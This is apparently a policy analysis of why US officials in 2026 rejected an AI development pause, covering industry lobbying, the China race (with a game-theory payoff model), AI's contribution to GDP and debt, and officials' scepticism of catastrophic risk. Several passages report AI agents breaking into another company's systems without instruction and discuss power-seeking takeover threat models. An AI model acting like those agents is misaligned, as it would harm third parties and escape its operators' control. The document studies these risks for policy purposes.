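Some companies may also have asked for restraint in public while paying for something else in private. OpenAI is the most likely case. Altman endorsed a slowdown in September, while a super PAC network that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund kept supporting candidates who wanted light regulation. In mid-October the network began running advertisements, through a new committee, for candidates who favoured data centres. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. However, the Brockmans' donations were personal, and filings date them to September 2025, a year before Altman's endorsement.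 Anthropic's spending mostly matched its public statements, although it too had asked for changes that weakened SB 1047.

Of these readings, continued opposition from investors and other companies fits the events best. It explains why a split in the industry did not change the government's position, and the people involved were close to the president. It still leaves a large role for Trump's own views, since he had chosen advisers who shared them. Treating "the industry" as a single lobby also has limits, because a slowdown would help some companies and hurt others. A leading developer that worries about being overtaken might welcome a limit on everyone, but a chip maker or a company trying to catch up has more to lose.

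Federal filings list the subjects and bills that lobbyists discussed but not the side they took, so they cannot show whether companies said one thing in public and another in private. In the second quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. Their reports for the last three months of 2026 are due on 20 January 2027 and should show whether they have since lobbied on SAFE or MONITOR.

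## Fear of falling behind China

President Trump publicly cited competition with China as his reason for rejecting the AI companies' call for a slowdown in September 2026. A country that pauses alone may lose its lead to a rival that keeps going, so an official can take the risks of AI seriously and still refuse to pause. But this is only an argument against pausing alone. Officials who fear falling behind also have a reason to ask China for a joint pause, and whether they have asked is a good test of how much that fear shapes their policy.

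### The argument as officials make it

On 13 September Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang report that House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. This objection applied to some extent to Dario Amodei's proposal, which would have begun with democratic countries and left China unrestricted at first.

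Roussel and colleagues cite one critic of a superintelligence ban, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He warned in October 2025 that a ban by one country would give China an enormous advantage. He pointed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, whose chief executive had recently announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

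Some officials also argue that a lead makes the country safer. Trump said in Ireland that winning would help address the risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is plausible for cyberattacks because a defender with a better model can find and fix weaknesses first. A lead can also give developers time to work on safety, but only if they are willing to give up some of it. It offers no protection if the leading country loses control of its own systems, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were American.

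### When racing pays

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when the officials' argument holds. Roussel and colleagues modelled two countries that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. They found that racing is the better choice under some assumptions, although two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

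A country scores 1 if it reaches superintelligence first and keeps control of it. It scores 0 if its rival does so, on the harsh assumption that the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both countries lose C, the harm of that disaster relative to the value of winning. If C is 3, losing control is three times as bad as winning is good.

A racing country that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while one that pauses has none. Racing also brings speed. Between equal rivals, a country that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Its average score is:

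(chance of winning) × (s − (1 − s) × C) − (chance of losing) × (1 − r) × C

Here s is the country's own level of safety and r is its rival's. Each is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The table applies this formula to two equal rivals.

| What the two countries do | Score if C = 1 | Score if C = 3 | Score if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
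| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It scores 0.57 instead of 0.50 if the rival pauses, and 0.28 instead of 0.06 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and score 0.28, although each would have scored 0.50 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it matches the situation officials describe.

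When C is 3, a country does best by copying its rival, so a joint pause is stable, but so is a race. When C is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does. It is only slightly better if the rival races, because pausing alone lowers the chance of disaster only from 15 to about 12 per cent.

For equal rivals, a joint pause becomes stable once C passes about 1.6. Once C passes about 8.9, a country should pause even if its rival keeps racing. These thresholds depend heavily on the other assumptions, as the next table shows.

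| Situation | Keeps to a joint pause if C is above | Pauses even if its rival races if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, but the loser still gets 30% of the winner's benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, but speed does less to decide the winner | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with a 73% chance of winning | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Follower with a 27% chance of winning | 2.8 | 13.4 |

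The country ahead in AI has less to gain from racing than its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. If the United States is ahead, as Trump says, it should be more willing than China to accept a joint pause. But a pause needs both countries, and the one behind has more reason to break it, so an American lead makes China harder to persuade.

Both the 15 per cent risk and the assumption that a pause removes it are open to dispute. Roussel and colleagues based the figure on surveys of experts, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If researchers learned little during a pause, much of the risk would remain afterwards, and the case for a pause would be weaker.

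### Why verification matters

Between the two thresholds, a country should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival is pausing too. For equal rivals, the formula puts the minimum confidence needed at 79 per cent if C is 2, 48 per cent if C is 3 and 20 per cent if C is 5. Verification, such as inspections that would reveal a secret training run, can supply this confidence. Without verification, two countries that both want a joint pause may still race.

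When C is below 1.6, a country would gain by racing even if it knew its rival had stopped. Verification could still help if it exposed cheating early enough for the other country to resume before it fell behind. The model doesn't include this possibility because each country chooses only once. Roussel and colleagues say in a footnote that the practical difficulty of verification could defeat a pause even when both countries would benefit from one.

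Inspectors could look for large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Rented computing is harder to track. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia or Brazil, so inspections limited to China and the United States would miss some of the capacity that both countries need to count.

### Voters rank China low

Voters do not seem to be pushing officials to race. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten preferred careful AI development to fast development. Republicans, men and voters aged 65 and over were more inclined towards speed than others, but majorities in every group still chose care (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

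In the September AP-NORC poll, competing with China ranked below human control of AI, protecting workers, limiting environmental harm, economic growth and, by a small margin, promoting innovation, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

Neither survey asked people whether they would give up the American lead, and the pause polls did not either. Fox's respondents also disagreed about who should oversee AI, with 28 per cent choosing the industry itself, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. A large majority favours care, but its members do not agree on which institution should act.

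### Chip sales as a test

If officials feared Chinese progress above all, they would try hard to keep the best chips out of China, but their record is mixed. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, but it was far more powerful than those Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell there. A year later it was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. According to AsiaOne, Bessent called this limit a "very firm line" and said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips.

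Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia, argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Chinese chip makers. The policy is coherent, but it accepts some help to Chinese AI in exchange for market share and revenue. Officials who accept that help for the sake of sales have less reason to treat any loss of ground to China as unacceptable when the benefit would be safety.

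In mid-November the Commerce Department also introduced a licence requirement aimed at data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using American chips there. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) links the timing to an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, which had emboldened members of Congress who wanted stricter controls. The article describes Huang as having an outsized influence on the White House's approach to China. The rule may therefore have been as much a response to political pressure as to any new worry about Chinese progress.

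How long the United States could safely pause depends partly on the size of its lead. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, but the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months. A long pause by the United States alone could use up that lead, though a short one probably would not, especially if chip controls slowed China at the same time. Strict controls would make an American pause safer, but officials who support controls have generally presented them as a way to win the race.

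### What Trump and Xi discussed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The September visit began less than two weeks after the company heads called for a slowdown, so it was an obvious chance to propose a joint slowdown.

The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Before meeting Xi, Trump had posted that he wanted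 to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He met Xi later that day, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. The September measures also had nothing to do with competition, and they did not set either country back in the race.

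Public accounts of the September and November meetings mention no American proposal to slow development jointly. Trump may have raised the idea in private, or he may have thought that asking would look weak or that China would cheat. But if China's unwillingness were the main obstacle, he would have had good reason to ask, because a refusal would have strengthened his case at home. American presidents negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union despite deep distrust. Trump is due to meet Xi again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

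### China's own position

Xi has been more willing than Trump to talk publicly about limits on AI. In Washington he said that both countries were responsible for keeping AI "always under human control". Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that, according to China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump the two sides could continue their dialogue and work together to prevent misuse. A commentary on the May summit from Fudan University's AI governance centre called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising (Fudan University, 2026).

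None of this is an offer to slow down. A government can promise human control while developing AI as fast as it can. In Shenzhen, Xi called AI and the digital economy "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged other countries to use AI to upgrade their industries, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). China also objects to American chip controls, which it says hold back its companies. It would probably want them eased before agreeing to a pause, since stopping now would preserve the American lead. Senators who predict that China would not pause may well be right, but as far as the public record shows, no American president has asked Xi whether it would.

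### How senators divided

At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." She wanted the United States to keep developing AI while strengthening its safeguards. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared much of her worry and described policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits.

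Liu reports that Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned what he called the "China hypothesis" by asking why a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents run loose in its economy. Those restrictions are a good reason to think that Chinese leaders would take a loss of control over AI seriously. In the model, that means a higher C for China, which makes a joint pause more stable. But a government can censor chatbots and restrict agents at home while it trains more capable models, so these restrictions do not show that China would slow its developers.

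The dispute did not follow party lines. It was partly factual, because Peters's objection depended on whether China would accept similar limits. A verified agreement would answer that objection, and might win over other legislators who worry about the risks but do not want their country to stop alone.

### Where the fear explains the refusal

A verified agreement would probably not persuade Trump to pause. His public statements, including his dismissal of the September warnings, imply that he thinks winning is worth a great deal and disaster is unlikely. Someone who believes this should race whatever China does, as a country does in the model when C is low. Such an official can sincerely cite China as a reason not to pause, but would see little reason to pause even if China did. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have become more concerned about the danger, citing President Biden's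 2023 executive order and several countries' safety institutes. Trump revoked that order, so the evidence fits the American government of 2026 poorly.

The fear also explains the lack of a pause better than the lack of milder rules. If the administration made its 30-day assessment of frontier models compulsory, it would delay each model by at most a month, and companies could keep training in the meantime. Compulsory audits would cause even less delay. Yet both remain voluntary, and Trump's statement in Shenzhen rejected "any" robust regulation, including rules that would barely affect the race.

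Competition with China is a strong explanation for why the United States will not pause alone, but a weak one for why it has not sought a joint pause or passed mandatory safety rules. China would fall behind the United States if it paused. Most other countries have no developers close to the frontier, so they have no lead over China to lose. If their governments fear falling behind, they are as likely to fear falling behind the United States, and they worry about losing investment rather than military power.

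## AI investment as a growth and budget strategy

Even governments far behind in the AI race may refuse a pause because they want the investment. The United States attracts more AI investment than any other country. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows the American economy growing at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, up from 2.2 per cent in the second. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision from a first estimate of 3.4 per cent to AI construction, software and consumer spending. A president who believes that AI produces most of this growth will expect a pause to cause a recession. AI's measured contribution is smaller than the figures politicians like to quote, but a sudden fall in AI spending or share prices could still do real damage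 to the economy.

### How an economy comes to lean on AI

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, is the sum of consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. A new data centre counts as investment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, already more than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s reached. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School expects the buildout to average about 2.8 per cent of GDP, more than the railway boom at its peak.

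AI also adds to growth through share prices. Investors expect AI to bring large profits, so shares rise, and people who own them feel richer and spend more. Bivens, of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, writes that people who say AI is keeping the economy out of recession can mean either this wealth effect or the investment itself. Knightley (2026) estimates the wealth effect for the bank ING in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* Household financial assets rose from $109 trillion to $142 trillion in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. He assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which gives about $500 billion of extra spending in total, or 0.44 per cent of GDP when spread over the period.

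That estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. It credits AI with the whole rise in wealth, although Furman finds that seven companies closely tied to the buildout account for only about two-fifths of the gain in American share values. But economists usually treat such a spending rate as annual, which would make the effect several times larger. Correcting for both gives about 0.6 per cent of GDP, while Furman's simulation gives 0.3 per cent.

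Tax receipts tend to rise and fall with share prices. Governments collect capital gains tax when shareholders sell at a profit, income tax when employees receive shares as pay, and more corporation tax when chip makers and cloud companies make larger profits. California is especially exposed because many of the companies are there and the state taxes capital gains as ordinary income. Governments get this money without raising tax rates, but it drops quickly when shares fall, so a government that has built it into its spending plans has a strong interest in keeping the AI boom going.

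### Growth before and after imports

If an American company spends $100 million on servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and American GDP does not change because the servers were produced in Taiwan. If the company spends the $100 million on a data centre building instead, nearly all of it goes to American builders, and GDP rises by almost $100 million.

Most AI spending is like the first purchase. Furman assumes that companies import about 90 per cent of their computers, 80 per cent of their communications equipment and 10 per cent of what goes into construction, which comes to 75 per cent overall. By the third quarter of 2026, spending had risen to 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. The 25 per cent not spent on imports is about 0.3 per cent of GDP, the same as in his full simulation.

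Fortune (2025) reports Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 per cent of GDP growth. This is the most quoted figure, and it does not subtract imports. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, attributes 0.97 of a percentage point of growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related investment, also without subtracting imports.

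Estimates that subtract imports are lower. Soto, Thieu and Allen of the Federal Reserve Board set out a method for subtracting them in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026). Axios reports their result for the first quarter of 2026 in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026): AI spending added 0.73 of a percentage point to growth of 2.1 per cent. According to the Turkish news outlet Harici, net imports of computers and parts had taken away 0.45 of a point, so the figure before imports was about 1.18. For the third quarter, the economist Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that imports of computers and chips roughly offset investment in computers and software.

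| Period | Estimate | AI's part in growth before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Furman, in Fortune | 92% | Not calculated |
| January to September 2025 | Rubinton and Patro | 0.97 point | Not calculated |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 1.18 points (56%) | 0.73 point (35%) |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | 44% | 36% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Econbrowser | Equal to the import drag | Close to zero |

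### Why the estimates differ

The national accounts do not list AI separately, so economists have to choose which categories to count. Soto and colleagues include software, data centres, power facilities and computers, but leave out communications equipment because it includes gear for mobile phones and broadcasting. In Knightley's broadest measure, technology investment accounts for half of growth, but that measure includes medical instruments and photocopiers. Excluding such items lowers the share to 44 per cent, and subtracting net imports lowers it to 36 per cent. Company accounts also mix AI-related assets with others. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, much of which is warehouses.

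A single quarter's figures can mislead about AI's contribution to growth. Analysts at the Russian firm Euler estimate in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 percentage points off US third-quarter growth. They link the surge in imports partly to a 15 per cent tariff on polysilicon products that was due on 4 December. Stockpiled chips count as inventories rather than investment in computers, so a calculation that subtracts them as imports but leaves out inventories will understate AI's contribution.

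AI's share of growth also swings widely when growth is weak. The American economy grew at a rate of only 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, so an AI contribution of a quarter of a point would have been more than 100 per cent of that growth, despite being a small amount of output.

It is harder to estimate what would have happened without the boom. Furman said of his 92 per cent figure that, without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other industries would have grown more. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, compare technology investment with its 2011–2022 trend and estimate that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about half a percentage point larger than it would otherwise have been. Knightley's estimate of about a third is a reasonable accounting figure for a full year, but it does not mean that growth would fall by a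 third if companies stopped building.

There is good evidence that the boom displaces other activity. Furman calculates that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers grew at a 37.4 per cent annual rate in the third quarter while investment in housing fell by 3.3 per cent. Some of the builders and credit now going to data centres would move to other projects during a pause, though not immediately.

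### What a fall in AI shares would cost

Furman simulated the boom in FRB/US, the model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. The model is roughly symmetrical, so a bust would have about the opposite effects of the boom, but faster. If the data centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Lower interest rates would soften the slowdown, mainly by helping industries such as housing.

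Other estimates are worse. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, formerly the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), wrote in *The Economist* that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth and cut GDP growth by about two percentage points. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter credit, would cut global growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

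The damage from an AI downturn would depend largely on who has lent money to the industry. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, reports that the big AI companies paid for nearly all their investment out of profits until late 2025. Then their capital spending overtook the cash from their operations, and they raised more than $100 billion of new debt and committed to hundreds of billions of dollars in future leases. A fall in share prices alone mostly makes shareholders poorer, but if borrowers default, lenders cut credit across the economy. General economic models capture such a credit crisis badly, so Furman's half-point is more a central estimate than a worst case.

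These figures describe a collapse of the whole boom, which an AI pause would not necessarily cause. But investors could react to a pause by selling, and no finance minister can be sure how far prices would fall.

### AI in debt forecasts

Faster growth makes public debt easier to carry. Leaving aside new borrowing, a country's debt rises relative to GDP when the interest rate on the debt exceeds the growth rate of the economy:

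change in debt ratio = (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio + deficit before interest

American federal debt held by the public is about 100 per cent of GDP. At that level, an extra half-point of growth each year lowers the ratio by about half a point a year, or around $170 billion at the economy's present size, and the additional tax revenue lowers it further. A government that expects this from AI can plan to borrow more, or put off unpopular cuts, without its forecasts showing debt out of control. The idea is now respectable enough to be the subject of a Brookings working paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026).

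The forecasts behind such hopes vary widely. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that two influential papers from 2024 use the same formula, which multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI can profitably do by the average saving on each. Daron Acemoglu put the share at about 4.6 per cent and the saving at about 14 per cent, which gives a total gain of roughly 0.7 per cent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used more optimistic inputs, and their median estimate was about 0.7 per cent every year. With debt at 100 per cent of GDP, the difference after a decade is more than six points of GDP. Both papers predate the much more capable models of 2026, which makes Acemoglu's low share of tasks look out of date, but a treasury cannot tell from a model's capability how fast ordinary firms will change the way they work.

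Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on productivity is still small and that the recent improvement in American productivity mostly began before generative AI spread, though they expect large effects later. Meanwhile the AI boom may be raising the government's borrowing costs. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, describes a widely held view, which he doubts, that AI spending caused most of a one-point rise in the ten-year Treasury rate over the past year. If a one-point rise lasted until the government had refinanced all its debt, it would cost about 1 per cent of GDP a year, twice what an extra half-point of growth would save.

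### National programmes

Many governments sought AI investment before they knew how large the gains would be. In January 2025 Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, with 50 recommendations, and announced £14 billion of private investment the same day. The government cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, which it valued at up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade. In September 2025 it announced a further £31 billion of investment from American technology companies.

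President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI in February 2025, just before a summit in Paris, and compared it to the American Stargate project. At the summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion.

| Government | Programme | Headline sum | What the state contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
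| United States | Stargate, January 2025 | $500 billion over four years, mostly private | Federal land and faster permits for data centres |
| Britain | AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | £14 billion at launch, private | Growth zones with faster planning approval and help with power |
| European Union | InvestAI, February 2025 | €200 billion, public and private | Part of a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres |
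| France | Paris summit pledges, February 2025 | €109 billion, mostly private and foreign | Prepared sites, nuclear electricity and a state bank's stake in the developer Mistral |
| United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi data centre campus, May 2025 | 5 gigawatts of planned capacity | Land, power and a state-backed fund, MGX, with shares in OpenAI and xAI |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, May 2025 | Several gigawatts planned | Full ownership at launch, through the sovereign wealth fund |
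| Japan | Chip and AI plan, November 2024 | ¥10 trillion by 2030 | Subsidies and shares in the chip maker Rapidus |

These sums are not comparable, and most are promises. They mix public and private money, cover different periods and sometimes include projects that companies would have built anyway. They are therefore better evidence of what leaders want credit for than of actual spending.

The form of a government's support also affects how much it would lose from a pause. A government that only offers planning permission can withdraw it at little direct cost. The Gulf states would lose money themselves, because their funds own part of the companies. Qatar's sovereign fund has also invested in Anthropic, and MGX was one of Stargate's first equity investors. The American government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel in August 2025. It holds no comparable stake in a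 leading model developer, but it has committed itself in other ways. Morris (2026) reports in *The “priorities gap” and the midterms* that President Trump was pushing data centres and gas power plants onto federal land in late August while telling communities that opposed them to "Let Data Reign".

China's growth seems to depend less on AI than US growth does. A June 2026 commentary in Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, estimates that AI adds 0.3 to 0.5 of a percentage point to annual growth in 2025 and 2026, or up to a tenth of the total. If so, a joint pause would take a smaller share of growth from China than from the United States, though China's leaders are counting on AI to modernise its industries.

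### What officials say they would lose

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited a report that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth. "A reversal would risk recession," he wrote on X. "We can't afford to go backwards." He was defending the AI boom in general rather than responding to a proposed pause, but the same reasoning applies to a pause. His figure is close to the estimates that don't subtract imports, which better support the case against restraint.

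Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In September 2026, Trump responded to the company heads by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted by Garekar. Trump also measures his own record by the growth figures. When the first third-quarter estimate came out on 29 October, he told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well", according to Rainey.

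Officials have a further reason to protect a boom they have claimed credit for. R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame for losses than about winning credit for gains, because voters react more strongly to losses. A pause would produce losses quickly, and the people who suffered would know whom to blame. In Furman's simulation, the investment and the share gains together lower unemployment by about 0.3 of a point, or roughly half a million jobs. If a pause prevented a disaster, nobody could point to the benefit, and sceptics would say the disaster had never been likely.

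But voters have shown little gratitude for the boom. Republicans lost control of Congress five days after Trump praised the growth figures. Knightley notes that the richest fifth of households by income hold 72 per cent of the country's wealth, so most voters gain little when shares rise, and many face higher costs. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's demand for memory chips and other inputs, together with rising software prices, have raised headline inflation. In an August poll by Morris's firm, nearly 60 per cent of adults named prices or inflation among the country's top three issues. A president who followed voters' priorities closely might see some advantage in a slower AI boom. Trump has instead defended the growth rate and the stock market, which he can cite as successes.

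### Whether dependence predicts refusal

If dependence on AI investment explained the lack of a pause, governments with less at stake should go further. No country without a frontier developer has ordered a pause, but these countries have no frontier training to halt, so what governments ask of others is better evidence. The Dutch government published September's international call for mandatory testing, although the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips and whose sales depend heavily on AI. The European Commission joined the call while running its InvestAI program. Both asked for compulsory rules despite their financial stake in AI, and governments with no such stake did not ask for a pause.

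Like lobbying, economic dependence on AI is a poor explanation for changes in American policy over time. Furman dates the start of the buildout to mid-2024, and the administration's resistance to oversight has eased a little as spending has climbed. Nor does dependence explain the lack of compulsory audits, since audits would hardly reduce investment. Some American communities have restricted data centres even though this directly reduces local investment.

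Supporters of a pause can also reply that it need not end the boom. Carollo and colleagues divide data centre work into research, training and inference (running finished models for users). A halt on training above a threshold would still allow inference, so hospitals and software firms could keep using existing models. Most of the expected productivity gains come from firms learning to use them. A pause might even raise some developers' profits, because they could keep selling current models without paying to develop the next ones.

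This reply is right about today's use of AI but too optimistic about investment. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which only about $2 billion went on serving users. Inference has grown a lot since then, but research and training still use much of the leading developers' computing capacity. Companies are also building data centres for models that do not exist yet, and share prices reflect the profits investors expect from those models. A short pause with a clear end might only delay orders, but an open-ended one, lasting until developers proved their systems safe, would make many planned data centres hard to justify.

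How much this should matter depends on what an official thinks a pause would prevent. If the whole boom collapsed as in Furman's simulation, American output would be about 0.75 per cent, or roughly $250 billion, lower by the second year. In September, Dario Amodei warned that a single swarm of rogue agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An official who found that warning credible could accept the lost output to reduce the risk of such damage, but one who considered it a hoax would see no reason to accept any loss.

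## Officials' doubts about catastrophic risk

In September 2026 President Trump and his closest advisers on AI called the danger of a catastrophe imaginary or exaggerated, so they saw little benefit to weigh against the economic cost of an AI pause. They mainly doubted that people could lose control of AI, with systems acting against their operators' wishes and nobody able to stop them. They took misuse by hackers and hostile governments much more seriously, and had already acted against it in June.

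### Whether a takeover could happen

Trump called the warnings a hoax on 14 September, in a phone call that Nvidia's Jensen Huang took on stage at a conference. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," Trump said. The day before, reporters in Ireland had asked him whether AI needed more regulation. Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we could put guardrails", but dismissing the dangers as "things that won't happen". He gave no reason for his certainty. According to Garekar, he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

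Researchers who doubt an AI takeover argue more convincingly that many things would have to go wrong in turn. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, broke it into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and estimated the chance of each by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Developers can build AI that plans and acts at an advanced level | 65% |
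| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5 per cent. A sceptic who halved each one would get less than 0.1 per cent, so modest doubts at each step can leave someone nearly certain that no catastrophe will happen.

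But Carlsmith's figures give a 5 per cent chance of the worst possible outcome, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. His probability for the first step looks low after the progress of the past few years, and setting it to 100 per cent raises the original total to about 8 per cent. In the July breach, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without being told to, which is evidence on the fourth step, although they did nowhere near $1 trillion of damage. An official who says flatly that a takeover "won't happen" needs to be almost sure that at least one step will fail, and Trump has not said which one.

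### Whether the warnings justify haste

House Speaker Mike Johnson was more guarded and did not deny the danger. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes him urging resistance to "some sort of emergency moratorium" because "it's got to be done right". Basu reports that he said he would recall the House to vote "if we had the solution". On the morning of the White House meeting, he hoped that any guardrails would be voluntary, according to Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026). David Sacks went further, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

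Past warnings give officials' doubts some support. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld its full GPT-2 model because it feared misuse, then released it within the year without any evident disaster. Even Dario Amodei now says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. A legislature that had acted on the 2023 letter would have halted work on weak models, and might have used up the public's patience before dangerous ones were built.

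Those warnings may have been early rather than wrong, however. Johnson himself said advances in AI had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete, and Congress will keep falling behind if it always waits for a settled solution. It could require audits or incident reports before knowing how to make AI safe, since the purpose of such rules is to find out. Johnson's objection is much stronger against an emergency halt than against compulsory testing.

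### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of the idea, George Stigler argued that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. An AI slowdown could have this effect. If every company slowed at once, the leaders would keep their lead, and a start-up would struggle with compliance costs that a company worth nearly $1 trillion could easily pay.

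Amodei had also suggested that the government exempt AI companies from antitrust law so they could discuss safety and coordinate. In a Bloomberg interview reported by the Chinese news site iFeng, Sacks called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that making products safe was a basic duty and that asking for an exemption in return felt like bargaining. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he preferred product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause, to a system of government approval. He did accept some regulation, calling transparency and audit standards a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the companies.

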